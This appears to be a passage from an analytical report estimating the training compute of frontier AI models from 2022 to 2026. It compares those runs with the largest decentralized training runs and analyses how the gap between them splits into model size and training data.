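xAI said that Grok 3 took about ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 2 took 3.0e25 FLOP, which implies about 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3, almost the same as the figure above. Epoch AI's own estimate for Grok 3 is about 50% higher. A longer run or a larger cluster would explain the difference.

When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed a slide indicating that the model used as much pretraining compute as Grok 3. That would put Grok 4's pretraining at 3.1e26 to 4.6e26 FLOP.

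The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on this stage as it had for Grok 3. That ratio doesn't give a total because xAI never disclosed the Grok 3 figure. The launch slide can be read as showing that reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, but "compute" could mean either operations or chip time.

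During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time writing out attempts one token at a time, so the chips perform perhaps a quarter to a third as many operations per second as in pretraining. If xAI gave both stages equal chip time, reinforcement learning would have added only about a quarter to a third as many operations as pretraining, though some outside observers have argued for a fifth.

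The table applies these possibilities to both figures for pretraining (calculated from the inputs above).

| Reinforcement learning compared with pretraining | Total if pretraining took 3.1e26 FLOP | Total if pretraining took 4.6e26 FLOP | Reinforcement learning's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth of the operations | 3.7e26 | 5.5e26 | 17% |
| Equal chip time, at a third of the speed | 4.1e26 | 6.1e26 | 25% |
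| Equal number of operations | 6.2e26 | 9.2e26 | 50% |

Epoch AI's figure of 5e26 FLOP is toward the lower end of this range. It fits best if reinforcement learning's share was a quarter or less. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a 1e27 FLOP run, but calls them dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 1e26.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Neither of the two major models OpenAI released in 2025 approached Grok 4 in training compute. Epoch AI's benchmark method gives the first, GPT-4.5, released in February, 6.4e25 FLOP, about three times the figure for GPT-4. But tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, writes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, which would be 2.1e26 FLOP. In the transcript quoted in *GPT 4.5*, Tootoonchian also says the team was "aiming for another 10x jump".

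The higher figure is more plausible, although it is an engineering target that OpenAI may not have reached. OpenAI needed several clusters for the run, which a threefold increase over GPT-4 would hardly have required. The benchmark method also tends to underestimate the compute of models that perform worse than expected for their compute, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing.

GPT-5 followed in August. Rough estimates put its training compute at about 6.6e25 FLOP, a third of the higher estimate for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI also concludes that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5. The lower estimate for GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 FLOP, would contradict that conclusion, but it comes from a different method than the GPT-5 estimate, so the two are not directly comparable.

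This broke with OpenAI's past practice. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue the pattern.

One obstacle was a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them and probably more, using about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. OpenAI also needed chips to answer users' questions and run experiments. It could have waited another year for new data centers, but competitors were releasing better models.

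OpenAI could also improve its models through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This method was still new, and for a time it produced gains comparable to those from larger pretraining runs with a small fraction of the compute. Epoch AI therefore attributes GPT-5's lower compute total to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs with GPT-6, once the easy gains had run out.

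As a result, the largest model was no longer necessarily the most capable. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) compares models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning (lower is better). According to Radar Digital's summary of the results, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities, against 149 for o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

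OpenAI and Anthropic measured loss on different text, and Anthropic did not run all the capability tests under the same settings, so small differences in these numbers mean little. Comparing the Claude models with each other avoids the first problem, since they all come from one company. According to Transformer, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its record compute.

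These estimates cover only the final training run, so they don't show that OpenAI was doing less computing overall. Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. It projects OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It also estimates that OpenAI's stock of chips grew from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Running at 40% of top speed, the 2025 stock could perform 6.6e25 operations in little more than a day (calculated from those figures), though about half of it was serving users.

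### 2026: what Anthropic disclosed

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known, although the leading companies had been releasing newer models for more than a year.

Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish gave rare firsthand evidence on December 4, when he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and some considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reported his remarks. Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. McCandlish added that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, and he credited many of the recent gains to better algorithms.

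The figure apparently covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion, cites a clarification to that effect from McCandlish's account on X. Radar Digital attributes the original statement to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, whose article on pretraining loss appeared the same day.

A much higher number had been circulating for Anthropic's largest model. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had guessed that Mythos 5 took about 1.3e27 FLOP. Nesov's model of what Nvidia's server racks allowed in 2026 has about 1.3 trillion active parameters and assumes that developers train on 120 tokens for each of them:

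6 × 1.3 trillion × 156 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP

None of these inputs comes from Anthropic. The result also depends heavily on the model's size, because a smaller model would need fewer tokens too. Halving the active parameters while keeping the same ratio of tokens to parameters would cut the total to a quarter.

#### Can all of these claims be true?

McCandlish was describing most Claude models, not all of them. Nesov replied that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 1e26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Todd had already suggested, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos's abilities might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute. Epoch AI's claim that Grok 4 was the largest known run is also compatible with a larger Mythos run, because the claim covers only runs with compute estimates.

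But Anthropic's statement does contradict the assumptions behind Nesov's earlier estimates. Nesov had put the Opus 4 models at about 3e26 FLOP and now thinks versions 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 1e26 FLOP. To explain the difference, Nesov reduced the assumed number of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion and the assumed tokens per parameter from 120 to 60. The formula then gives 7.3e25 FLOP instead of 3.0e26.

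If the lower ratio of tokens to parameters also applies to Mythos 5, its estimated total compute falls from 1.2e27 to about 6e26 FLOP at the same model size. In the same discussion, Nesov supposes 3e26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. Anthropic's largest run could therefore have used somewhat more or somewhat less compute than Grok 4. The guess of 1.3e27 now looks too high.

Some of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about number format. Nesov assumed 8-bit numbers in the earlier figure for the Opus models and 16-bit numbers in the newer one. Chips generally perform at least twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the FLOP totals of two runs that use the same chips for the same time can differ by a factor of two. The reports on McCandlish's statement do not specify a format.

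They also leave open how Anthropic counts compute that several models share. Nesov suspects that the company keeps training some older models instead of starting from scratch, and that it may have used Mythos to help train Opus 4.8 through distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute spent upstream of the final system. If Nesov is right, some of the compute for Mythos would then count toward Opus 4.8, and fewer Claude models might fall below 1e26 FLOP.

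#### The other companies

A limit on most of Anthropic's models is weak evidence about those of OpenAI, Google or xAI. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, but said Anthropic has no access to their data. If Anthropic is more efficient, the largest run of 2026 may well belong to another company.

None of the few available forecasts predicts a run far above 1e27 FLOP. Josh You told Transformer in 2025 that he did not expect a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027. Nesov now expects about 1.5e27 FLOP for the pretraining run that Anthropic postponed until January 2027.

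Published guesses for Anthropic's largest 2026 model range from 3e26 to 1.3e27 FLOP. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP falls within that range and is a reasonable stand-in for 2026, though it is not a measurement.

### Has frontier compute kept growing fivefold a year?

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The increase from PaLM in 2022 to Grok 4 in 2025 averaged 5.8-fold a year, near the top of that interval.

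But growth was uneven. The compute used by each year's largest run grew about 20-fold from 2022 to 2023, barely changed in 2024 and grew about 13-fold in 2025. These jumps partly reflect release dates and errors in individual estimates, so the average over several years is more informative than any single year's change.

The average depends heavily on xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Without them, the highest estimate for 2025 would be 2.1e26 FLOP for GPT-4.5 or, if that figure is too high, 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4. Growth since 2022 would then have been about fourfold a year. The estimate for Opus 4 is among the weakest in Epoch AI's list. It assumes that Opus 4 was considerably larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and perhaps comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which gives a likely range of 5e25 to 2e26. McCandlish's statement does not cover Opus 4, a 2025 model, but it makes the lower half of that range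 more likely.

If the fivefold trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run of 2026 would have used about 2.5e27 FLOP. Even Nesov's original guess for Mythos 5 is only half that. Either growth slowed in 2026 or a company completed a much larger run without revealing its size. Too little is public to rule out the second.

### Fewer disclosures, and a call to reverse the trend

Google published the parameter and token counts of its largest model in 2022, and Meta did the same in 2024. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that by late 2026, no company had reported a compute figure for any of the leading models. Almost none of the leading models released over the previous year had even a rough outside estimate. Ritchie adds that about half of the notable models are missing from the standard chart of training compute for the same reason.

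That chart, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*, uses different colors for company figures and Epoch AI's estimates, and most of its points are estimates. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, call for AI companies to be required to publish the training compute of their models.

The main argument for this is that without compute figures, outsiders cannot tell how much progress has come from more compute and how much from better methods. The difference matters because more compute requires chip factories, data centers and power plants, which take years to build, while better methods can spread much faster. Progress that came mainly from methods would therefore be harder to predict and would give governments less time to react. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* had earlier made a similar case to researchers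 and offered them a calculator to work out their totals.

Publishing the numbers would take little effort because companies already track them, which Ritchie notes they must do for regulatory reporting. Companies usually keep the totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that disclosure would have a downside for Anthropic but thought the matter important enough to justify it.

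Comparing the figures would be harder. Kevin Lacker, commenting on Ritchie's article, objected that companies could count FLOP in different ways and that an operation on an older chip is not equivalent to one on a newer system. A common rule for how to count different number formats and shared training would remove much of the problem. Even without such a rule, the errors would probably be far smaller than those in the weakest outside estimates, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

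OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish their pretraining loss over time instead of compute figures. This shows how fast their models are improving at predicting text, but it can't replace a compute figure because better data and algorithms also reduce the loss.

The table gives the main estimates for each year. For disclosed runs, the ranges allow for the roughly 10% difference between ways of calculating the total. The range for Gemini 1.0 Ultra allows for a factor-of-five error, the upper end of the errors that Epoch AI found for its benchmark method. The other ranges come from the competing estimates and calculations described above. None of the ranges are formal confidence intervals.

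| Year | Run | Central value (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | PaLM 540B (largest) | 2.5e24 | 2.3e24–2.8e24 | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 2.1e25 | 1.8e25–3.4e25, if the leak is accurate | Hardware |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra (largest) | 5.0e25 | 1e25–2.5e26 | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (largest documented) | 3.8e25 | 3.4e25–4.2e25 | Disclosed parameters and tokens |
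| 2025 | Grok 3 | 4.6e26 | 3.1e26–4.6e26 | Hardware and company statements |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 2.1e26 | 6.4e25–2.1e26 | Reported multiple of GPT-4; benchmark scores for the lower figure |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 6.6e25 | Less than GPT-4.5 | Rough outside estimate |
| 2025 | Grok 4 (largest) | 5e26 | 3.7e26–9.2e26 | Hardware and company statements |
| 2026 | Largest run not established | 5e26 as a stand-in | 3e26–1.3e27 | Guesses about Anthropic's largest model; no disclosed total |

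## How large was the gap each year, and did it shrink?

The largest frontier run used about 20,000 times as much compute as the largest decentralized run in 2022, about 630 times as much in 2024 and about 1,700 times as much in 2025. The best available figure for 2026 is about 1,000 times. Nearly all the narrowing happened between 2022 and 2024. The changes since then are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

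### The yearly ratios

For 2022, the calculation divides Google's PaLM by Together AI's GPT-JT:

2.5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.3 × 10²⁰ ≈ 20,000

Both totals come from published parameter and token counts, so the ratio should be accurate to within about 10%. However, a short fine-tune like GPT-JT may not be the right run to use for the comparison.

There is no ratio for 2023 because nobody documented a decentralized run large enough to compare. The gap probably widened. Gemini 1.0 Ultra took about 20 times as much compute as PaLM, so a decentralized run would have needed about 2.5e21 FLOP to keep the gap at 20,000-fold. To reach that total, the CocktailSGD experiments would have had to train a 20-billion-parameter model on about 21 billion tokens, six times as many as GPT-JT processed.

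In 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 provide the firmest comparison after 2022:

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ 6 × 10²² ≈ 630

The main uncertainty is whether Llama was the year's largest run. The compute estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are uncertain enough that either could have used twice as much as Llama, which would make the gap about 1,300-fold.

Neither total for 2025 is as solid. Dividing xAI's Grok 4 by Nous Research's Consilience gives

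5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 2.9 × 10²³ ≈ 1,700

With the lowest estimate for Grok 4 and the highest for Consilience, the result falls to about 600. The opposite combination gives 3,200.

The 2026 calculation has a good denominator, Covenant-72B, but no established numerator. With Grok 4 as a stand-in for the year's largest frontier run, it is

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 4.8 × 10²³ ≈ 1,000

The gap appears to shrink from 2025 because the same frontier run is used for both years. Vladimir Nesov's original guess of 1.3e27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5 would put the gap at 2,700 times, while the low guess of 3e26 FLOP for Anthropic's largest model would put it at 630 times. If any company trained a model with more than about 8.3e26 FLOP in 2026, the gap widened from 2025.

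A much lower figure, about 200, comes from Anthropic's statement that most of its 2026 models took less than 1e26 FLOP. The 1e26 FLOP figure is an upper limit for most Claude models, not an estimate for the largest frontier run.

The 2026 denominator could also change if a larger decentralized run were discovered, but Orion-100B and the other known candidates used far too little compute to change it.

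The table gives all the ratios, calculated from the unrounded totals. The ranges combine the high and low estimates for both decentralized and frontier runs. The last column shows how long the decentralized run would take in a data center that completes the frontier run in 90 days.

| Year | Frontier run (FLOP) | Decentralized run (FLOP) | Gap | Range | Time at frontier speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
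| 2022 | PaLM, 2.5e24 | GPT-JT, 1.3e20 | 20,000 | 18,000–22,000 | 6.5 minutes |
| 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0e25 | No comparable run | – | – | – |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8e25 | INTELLECT-1, 6e22 | 630 | 570–1,300 | 3.4 hours |
| 2025 | Grok 4, 5e26 | Consilience, 2.9e23 | 1,700 | 600–3,200 | 1.2 hours |
| 2026 | Grok 4 as a stand-in, 5e26 | Covenant-72B, 4.8e23 | 1,000 | 600–2,700 | 2.1 hours |

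The ranges for the last three years overlap almost entirely. A constant gap of 1,000 would fit all of them.

### Was it progress, or a slow year at the frontier?

Between 2022 and 2024 the decentralized record rose about 470-fold and the frontier record 15-fold, so the gap shrank by a factor of 31. In 2025 the gap almost tripled. Decentralized compute grew 4.8-fold, normally enough to keep up, but frontier compute grew 13-fold.

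Part of the reason is that frontier compute grew unusually slowly in 2024. If it had grown steadily from PaLM, released in April 2022, at the fivefold annual rate that Epoch AI estimates, it would have reached 1.0e26 FLOP by July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. That is 2.7 times what Meta used. By July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, it would have reached about 4.8e26 FLOP, almost exactly the estimate for that model.

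Comparing each decentralized run with this trend on the day the run finished removes the effect of slow years and sudden jumps. By this measure, the gap is a factor of about 57,000 for GPT-JT, 2,900 for INTELLECT-1, 2,000 for Consilience, and between 2,200 and 3,000 for Covenant-72B, depending on when in early 2026 its training ended. The gap still shrinks about 20-fold between GPT-JT and INTELLECT-1, then stays roughly level.

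These figures are higher than the yearly ratios because the trend keeps rising between releases. The 2026 figures also assume that frontier growth continued at the old rate, which nobody outside the companies can confirm. Still, the comparison suggests that decentralized training did not fall back after INTELLECT-1, whose ratio of 630 is so low partly because frontier compute had barely grown since the previous year.

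### Epoch AI's estimate: 20-fold growth against fivefold

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that frontier runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as decentralized runs. It also estimated that the compute of decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier runs. At those rates, the gap shrinks to a quarter of its size every year.

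The figure of 1,000 is consistent with the ratios above. Epoch AI compared Grok 4 with three decentralized models, which it estimates used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. Grok 4 would have used about 8,300 times as much compute as the smallest and about 830 times as much as the largest, so the figure of 1,000 fits only models near the top of that range.

The growth rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how long the increase took. A 600,000-fold increase is 20-fold a year over about 4.4 years, or 14-fold a year over five. Even the lower rate is well above the frontier's, so the gap almost certainly shrank greatly over the whole period. A final gap of 1,000-fold implies a starting gap of between 190,000-fold and 470,000-fold.

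But the series starts at only about 1e18 FLOP in 2020, which one H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do in 42 minutes. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chip about three days, so in the early years researchers could multiply the record just by running a bigger experiment. Covenant-72B would take that chip 38 years. Increases on that scale require many expensive servers and people willing to supply them for months.

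Most of the growth also came early. In November 2024, INTELLECT-1 used 60,000 times as much compute as the starting point, so the increase in 2025 was only tenfold. If Consilience used 2.9e23 FLOP instead of 6e23, the top of Epoch AI's range, the 2025 increase was less than fivefold.

#### Recalculating the rate

A separate calculation uses the dates of the record runs. Covenant-72B's pretraining ended sometime between late December 2025 and March 10, 2026, so the table gives a range for every interval that ends with that run.

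| Interval | Increase in compute | Time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-JT to INTELLECT-1 | 470-fold | 24 months | 22-fold |
| INTELLECT-1 to Consilience | 4.8-fold | 9 months | 8.7-fold |
| Consilience to Covenant-72B | 1.65-fold | 5–7 months | 2.4- to 3.7-fold |
| INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B | 7.9-fold | 13–16 months | 4.9- to 6.5-fold |
| GPT-JT to Covenant-72B | 3,700-fold | 37–39 months | 12- to 14-fold |

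The rate over the first interval closely matches Epoch AI's, and the rate over the full period is somewhat lower. From INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, however, growth was only about 5- to 6.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier growth is fourfold to sixfold a year. The gap was therefore roughly level, meaning that it could have grown by up to about a fifth each year or shrunk by up to a little over a third.

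Even 5- to 6.5-fold a year may be too high, because the calculation stops on the day of a new record. No larger decentralized run is known to have finished in the nine months after Covenant AI's announcement. The record rose 7.9-fold in the two years from INTELLECT-1 to early December 2026, or 2.8-fold a year. The known frontier record has not risen since July 2025 either, but secrecy is the likely explanation. Decentralized projects, by contrast, have good reason to publicize a record and usually do.

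The slowdown depends partly on how much compute Consilience used. If that run used 6e23 FLOP, decentralized compute grew about 24-fold a year from INTELLECT-1 until August 2025, and Epoch AI's rate still held when Consilience ended. Covenant-72B would then have fallen short of the record, and growth would have stopped rather than gradually slowed.

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind in both compute and model size, which would be wrong if the higher figure for Consilience were right. Their claim is not independent evidence against that figure, because they were describing their own model and are also the source of the lower token count for Consilience. Compute increased 7.9-fold from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, whichever Consilience figure is right.

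Epoch AI's 20-fold rate is therefore fairly accurate for the years up to 2024, when the field moved from small experiments to its first full pretraining run, but it describes the period since then poorly.

### Do other ways of counting change the answer?

The table recalculates the gap under different assumptions.

| Assumption | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 20,000 | 630 | 1,700 | 1,000 |
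| Include the pretraining of base models | 170 | 630 or less | 140 or less | 1,000 or less |
| Leave out Consilience | 20,000 | 630 | Up to 8,300 | 1,000 |
| Use Epoch AI's upper figure for Consilience | 20,000 | 630 | 830 | 1,000 |
| Leave out xAI's models | 20,000 | 630 | 730 | 630–2,700 |
| Use Anthropic's models only | – | 600 | 520 | Under 210 for most models |
| Compare pretraining only | 20,000 | 630 | 1,100–1,600 | 650–970 |

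#### Base models

Only the first change removes the large drop between 2022 and 2024. GPT-JT began as GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on 402 billion tokens, according to its model card. Counting that training adds about 1.4e22 FLOP, more than a hundred times what Together AI's fine-tuning took. The 2022 gap falls from 20,000 to about 170, so the gap appears to widen by 2024.

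This way of counting would also have to apply to later years. INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which belongs to a model family that Alibaba says it trained on up to 18 trillion tokens. If the 32-billion-parameter version was trained on all of them, its pretraining took about 3.5e24 FLOP, and the 2025 gap is a factor of about 140. Both this figure and the 170 for 2022 mainly reflect the size of the models other organizations had made available to download, so their similarity doesn't show that nothing changed.

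Leaving GPT-JT out is more reasonable, since it was not trained from scratch. The 2022 figure then has to come from Epoch AI's growth trend, which implies a decentralized run of about 4e20 FLOP and a gap of around 6,000 times. That is still ten times the gap in 2024. No known decentralized run in 2022 reached the roughly 4e21 FLOP needed to make the gap as small as it was in 2024. Training a 6-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens, for example, would have used that much compute.

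#### Consilience

The 2025 figure depends on Consilience, which arguably should not set a yearly record because it covered only 6% of its planned tokens. Without it, the figure would be much worse. The other two models in Epoch AI's range used at least 6e22 FLOP, so the gap could have been as large as 8,300.

It is better to count Consilience because the machines did perform those operations. If Nous Research had finished the run as planned, the gap would have been about 100. The 2025 result could thus have been anywhere between 100 and 1,700, depending on whether one company continued one run.

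#### Largest or typical?

xAI had just as much influence on the other side of the ratio. Without Grok 3 and Grok 4, the largest frontier run of 2025 would probably have been GPT-4.5, at about 2.1e26 FLOP. The gap would have been 730, hardly different from 2024. With the estimate of 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4 instead, it would have been 520.

The gap could reasonably be measured against a typical leading model instead, because the largest run no longer produces the best model. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 147.4 for Grok 4, although rough estimates suggest GPT-5 used about an eighth of the compute. GPT-5 used only about 230 times as much compute as Consilience.

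Comparing decentralized runs with one company's models avoids choosing a different "typical" model each year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet used an estimated 600 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and Claude Opus 4 used about 520 times as much as Consilience. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 210 times as much as Covenant-72B. By this measure, the gap has shrunk by about two-thirds since 2024, or more, because some of the 2026 models were well below the 1e26 limit.

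This is the best evidence that the gap is still closing, but it comes from one company, and the comparison changes from individual models to "most" models. Anthropic's largest models may be the ones the statement leaves out, and other companies' models could also be larger. Epoch AI identified Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 1e26 FLOP and projected that there would be around 30 by the start of 2027. Unless growth has slowed, models of that size should now be fairly common.

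The gap is measured against the largest run, which shows how much computation a company can put into one model. A typical model shows how much computation is enough to compete near the top. Since 2024, decentralized projects may have gained on typical models without gaining on the largest run.

#### Pretraining and experiments

Grok 4's total includes an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning, while the decentralized totals cover little besides pretraining. Excluding reinforcement learning reduces Grok 4's total to between 3.1e26 and 4.6e26 FLOP and the 2025 gap to a factor of 1,100 to 1,600. This change is too small to affect the overall pattern.

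Counting all the experiments that preceded each model could matter more. Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than half of research compute spending at all three companies it compared, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same is true of the frontier companies, counting everything would more than double their compute totals. But decentralized projects experiment too, and Macrocosmos used about 200 times as much compute on small trial models as on Orion-100B. Too few projects publish such figures to tell whether including experiments would widen or narrow the gap.

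#### Dates

Moving runs between years can greatly change individual ratios. Dating GPT-4 to 2022, when OpenAI finished training it, would raise that year's gap to about 165,000. Treating Gemini 1.0 Ultra as a 2024 model would raise the 2024 gap from 630 to about 830. Counting Covenant-72B as a 2025 run would lower that year's gap to about 1,000.

xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, three months after INTELLECT-1 finished, so the two were probably in training at the same time. Grok 3 used about 7,700 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1. Comparing the runs under way in November 2024, instead of the models already released, would have given a gap more than ten times the official one for that year.

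If Grok 3 were counted for 2024, the gap would shrink steadily, from 7,700 in 2024 to 1,700 in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026, although the last drop comes from using Grok 4 for both 2025 and 2026. Dating models by when they were trained instead of when they were released would also move GPT-4 to 2022, so the early drop would still be about 20-fold, from 165,000 to 7,700. None of the other changes produces a steady decline from 2024 to 2026.

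### How much can four runs prove?

A trend based on four decentralized runs is fragile, but some parts of it are more reliable than others. Without INTELLECT-1, 2024 would have no well-documented large run, but the gap would still fall from 20,000 in 2022 to 1,700 in 2025. Removing Consilience or Covenant-72B would not affect the early drop. Only the 2022 starting point is hard to replace, and Epoch AI's longer series supports the same conclusion.

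The widening of the gap between 2024 and 2025 is much less certain. It would disappear if Grok 4 had used 1.8e26 FLOP instead of 5e26, an error of a factor of 2.7. Epoch AI allows for errors of up to a factor of three even in the estimates it labels "confident". With the upper figure for Consilience, the widening would disappear if Grok 4 had used 3.8e26 FLOP, which is plausible.

Statistical methods can't do much about this, because the four points are not a random sample. Each is the largest run that someone chose to pay for and announce. A growth rate fitted to them would look more precise than it is, and a single new run could change the recent rate substantially. If a decentralized project had finished a run of 5e24 FLOP, about the size originally planned for Consilience, in December 2026, growth since INTELLECT-1 would have been about ninefold a year, and the gap would have been about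 100-fold.

The size of the gap is more certain than whether it grew or shrank. In every year with data, the largest frontier run used at least 500 times as much compute as the participants in a decentralized run supplied themselves, even with the estimates most favorable to the decentralized side.

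## Does the gap lie in model size or in training data?

In 2024 the gap lay in both model size and training data. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had 40 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1 and was trained on 16 times as many tokens. Decentralized projects have since used nearly all their extra compute to increase model size, so they now trail most leading open models only in data. The largest closed models are probably still well ahead in both, though their developers publish neither number.

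### Splitting the ratio

The factor of six in the compute formula cancels when one run is divided by another, which leaves a parameter ratio times a token ratio. For PaLM and GPT-JT in 2022, this gives

(540 billion ÷ 6 billion) × (780 billion ÷ 3.53 billion) ≈ 90 × 221 ≈ 20,000

and for Llama 3.1 405B and INTELLECT-1 in 2024

(405 billion ÷ 10 billion) × (15.6 trillion ÷ 1 trillion) ≈ 40.5 × 15.6 ≈ 630

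Between the two years, the token ratio fell 14-fold and the parameter ratio only 2.2-fold, so most of the narrowing came from training data. This is mainly because GPT-JT was a short fine-tune. If the pretraining of its base model is included, the 2022 token ratio drops from 221 to 1.9, and the 2022 gap is almost entirely due to model size.

The frontier runs changed too. Llama has a quarter fewer parameters than PaLM, but Meta trained it on 20 times as many tokens, so the whole increase in compute came from data.

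The compute gap comes more from training data if the frontier model saw more tokens per parameter than the decentralized one, and more from model size if it saw fewer. Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker* lists Llama 3.1 405B at 38.5 tokens per parameter. INTELLECT-1 had 100, so the 2024 gap came more from model size.

### A trillion tokens every time

The three large decentralized pretraining runs used about the same amount of text. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 1 trillion tokens, Consilience on 1.2 trillion and Covenant-72B on 1.1 trillion. Their parameter counts rose from 10 billion to 40 billion and then 72 billion. From the first run to the last, parameters grew 7.2-fold and tokens 1.1-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add, model size accounts for 95% of the growth in compute. Tokens per parameter fell from 100 to 30 and then to 15.

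A shortage of text can't explain this. Nous Research had planned to train Consilience on 20 trillion tokens. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, gathered 25.25 trillion tokens from 152 open datasets. Removing duplicates left about 23.1 trillion, and Covenant-72B was trained on less than 5% of that amount.

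The projects lacked the compute to process more text with models of this size. They could have trained smaller models on more text. The compute used for Covenant-72B, for example, could have trained a 10-billion-parameter model on 7.9 trillion tokens. The projects probably preferred larger models partly because the runs were also demonstrations of a training method. Peers must send each other larger messages to train a larger model, so it is a harder test of whether their internet connections can handle the traffic.

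### How many tokens should a model see?

Training runs that use the same compute can differ widely in model size and amount of training data. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes two earlier Marin runs of roughly 1e23 FLOP each. One model used 16 billion parameters per token and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, while the other used 2 billion and was trained on 10 trillion.

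Google DeepMind looked for the best split in its 2022 Chinchilla study, which fitted a formula to the results of many training runs. *Making LLMs faster without sacrificing accuracy* (2026) lists its ingredients. In the usual notation it is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part of it that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grows. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs.

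With compute fixed, doubling the parameters means halving the tokens, which lowers the second term but raises the third. The best split minimizes the sum of the two terms. Because α and β turned out to be similar, the best model size and the best amount of data grow at about the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, the best model is about ten times as large and is trained on about ten times as much text. At the scale of the study, the best ratio was roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

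Google DeepMind tested the result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed the company's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. PaLM, with 1.4 tokens per parameter, was also far too large for its data by this standard. Google could have spent the same compute on 145 billion parameters and 2.9 trillion tokens.

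Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized run of 2026, comes close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. At exactly that ratio, the same compute would train a model with 63 billion parameters on 1.26 trillion tokens. Covenant-72B has nearly as many parameters as Chinchilla itself and was trained on about a fifth less text.

#### What developers do now

Few developers still aim for 20 training tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla rule minimizes training compute, but a model also uses compute every time someone runs it, and larger models use more. If many people will use a model, training a smaller one on more data takes less compute overall.

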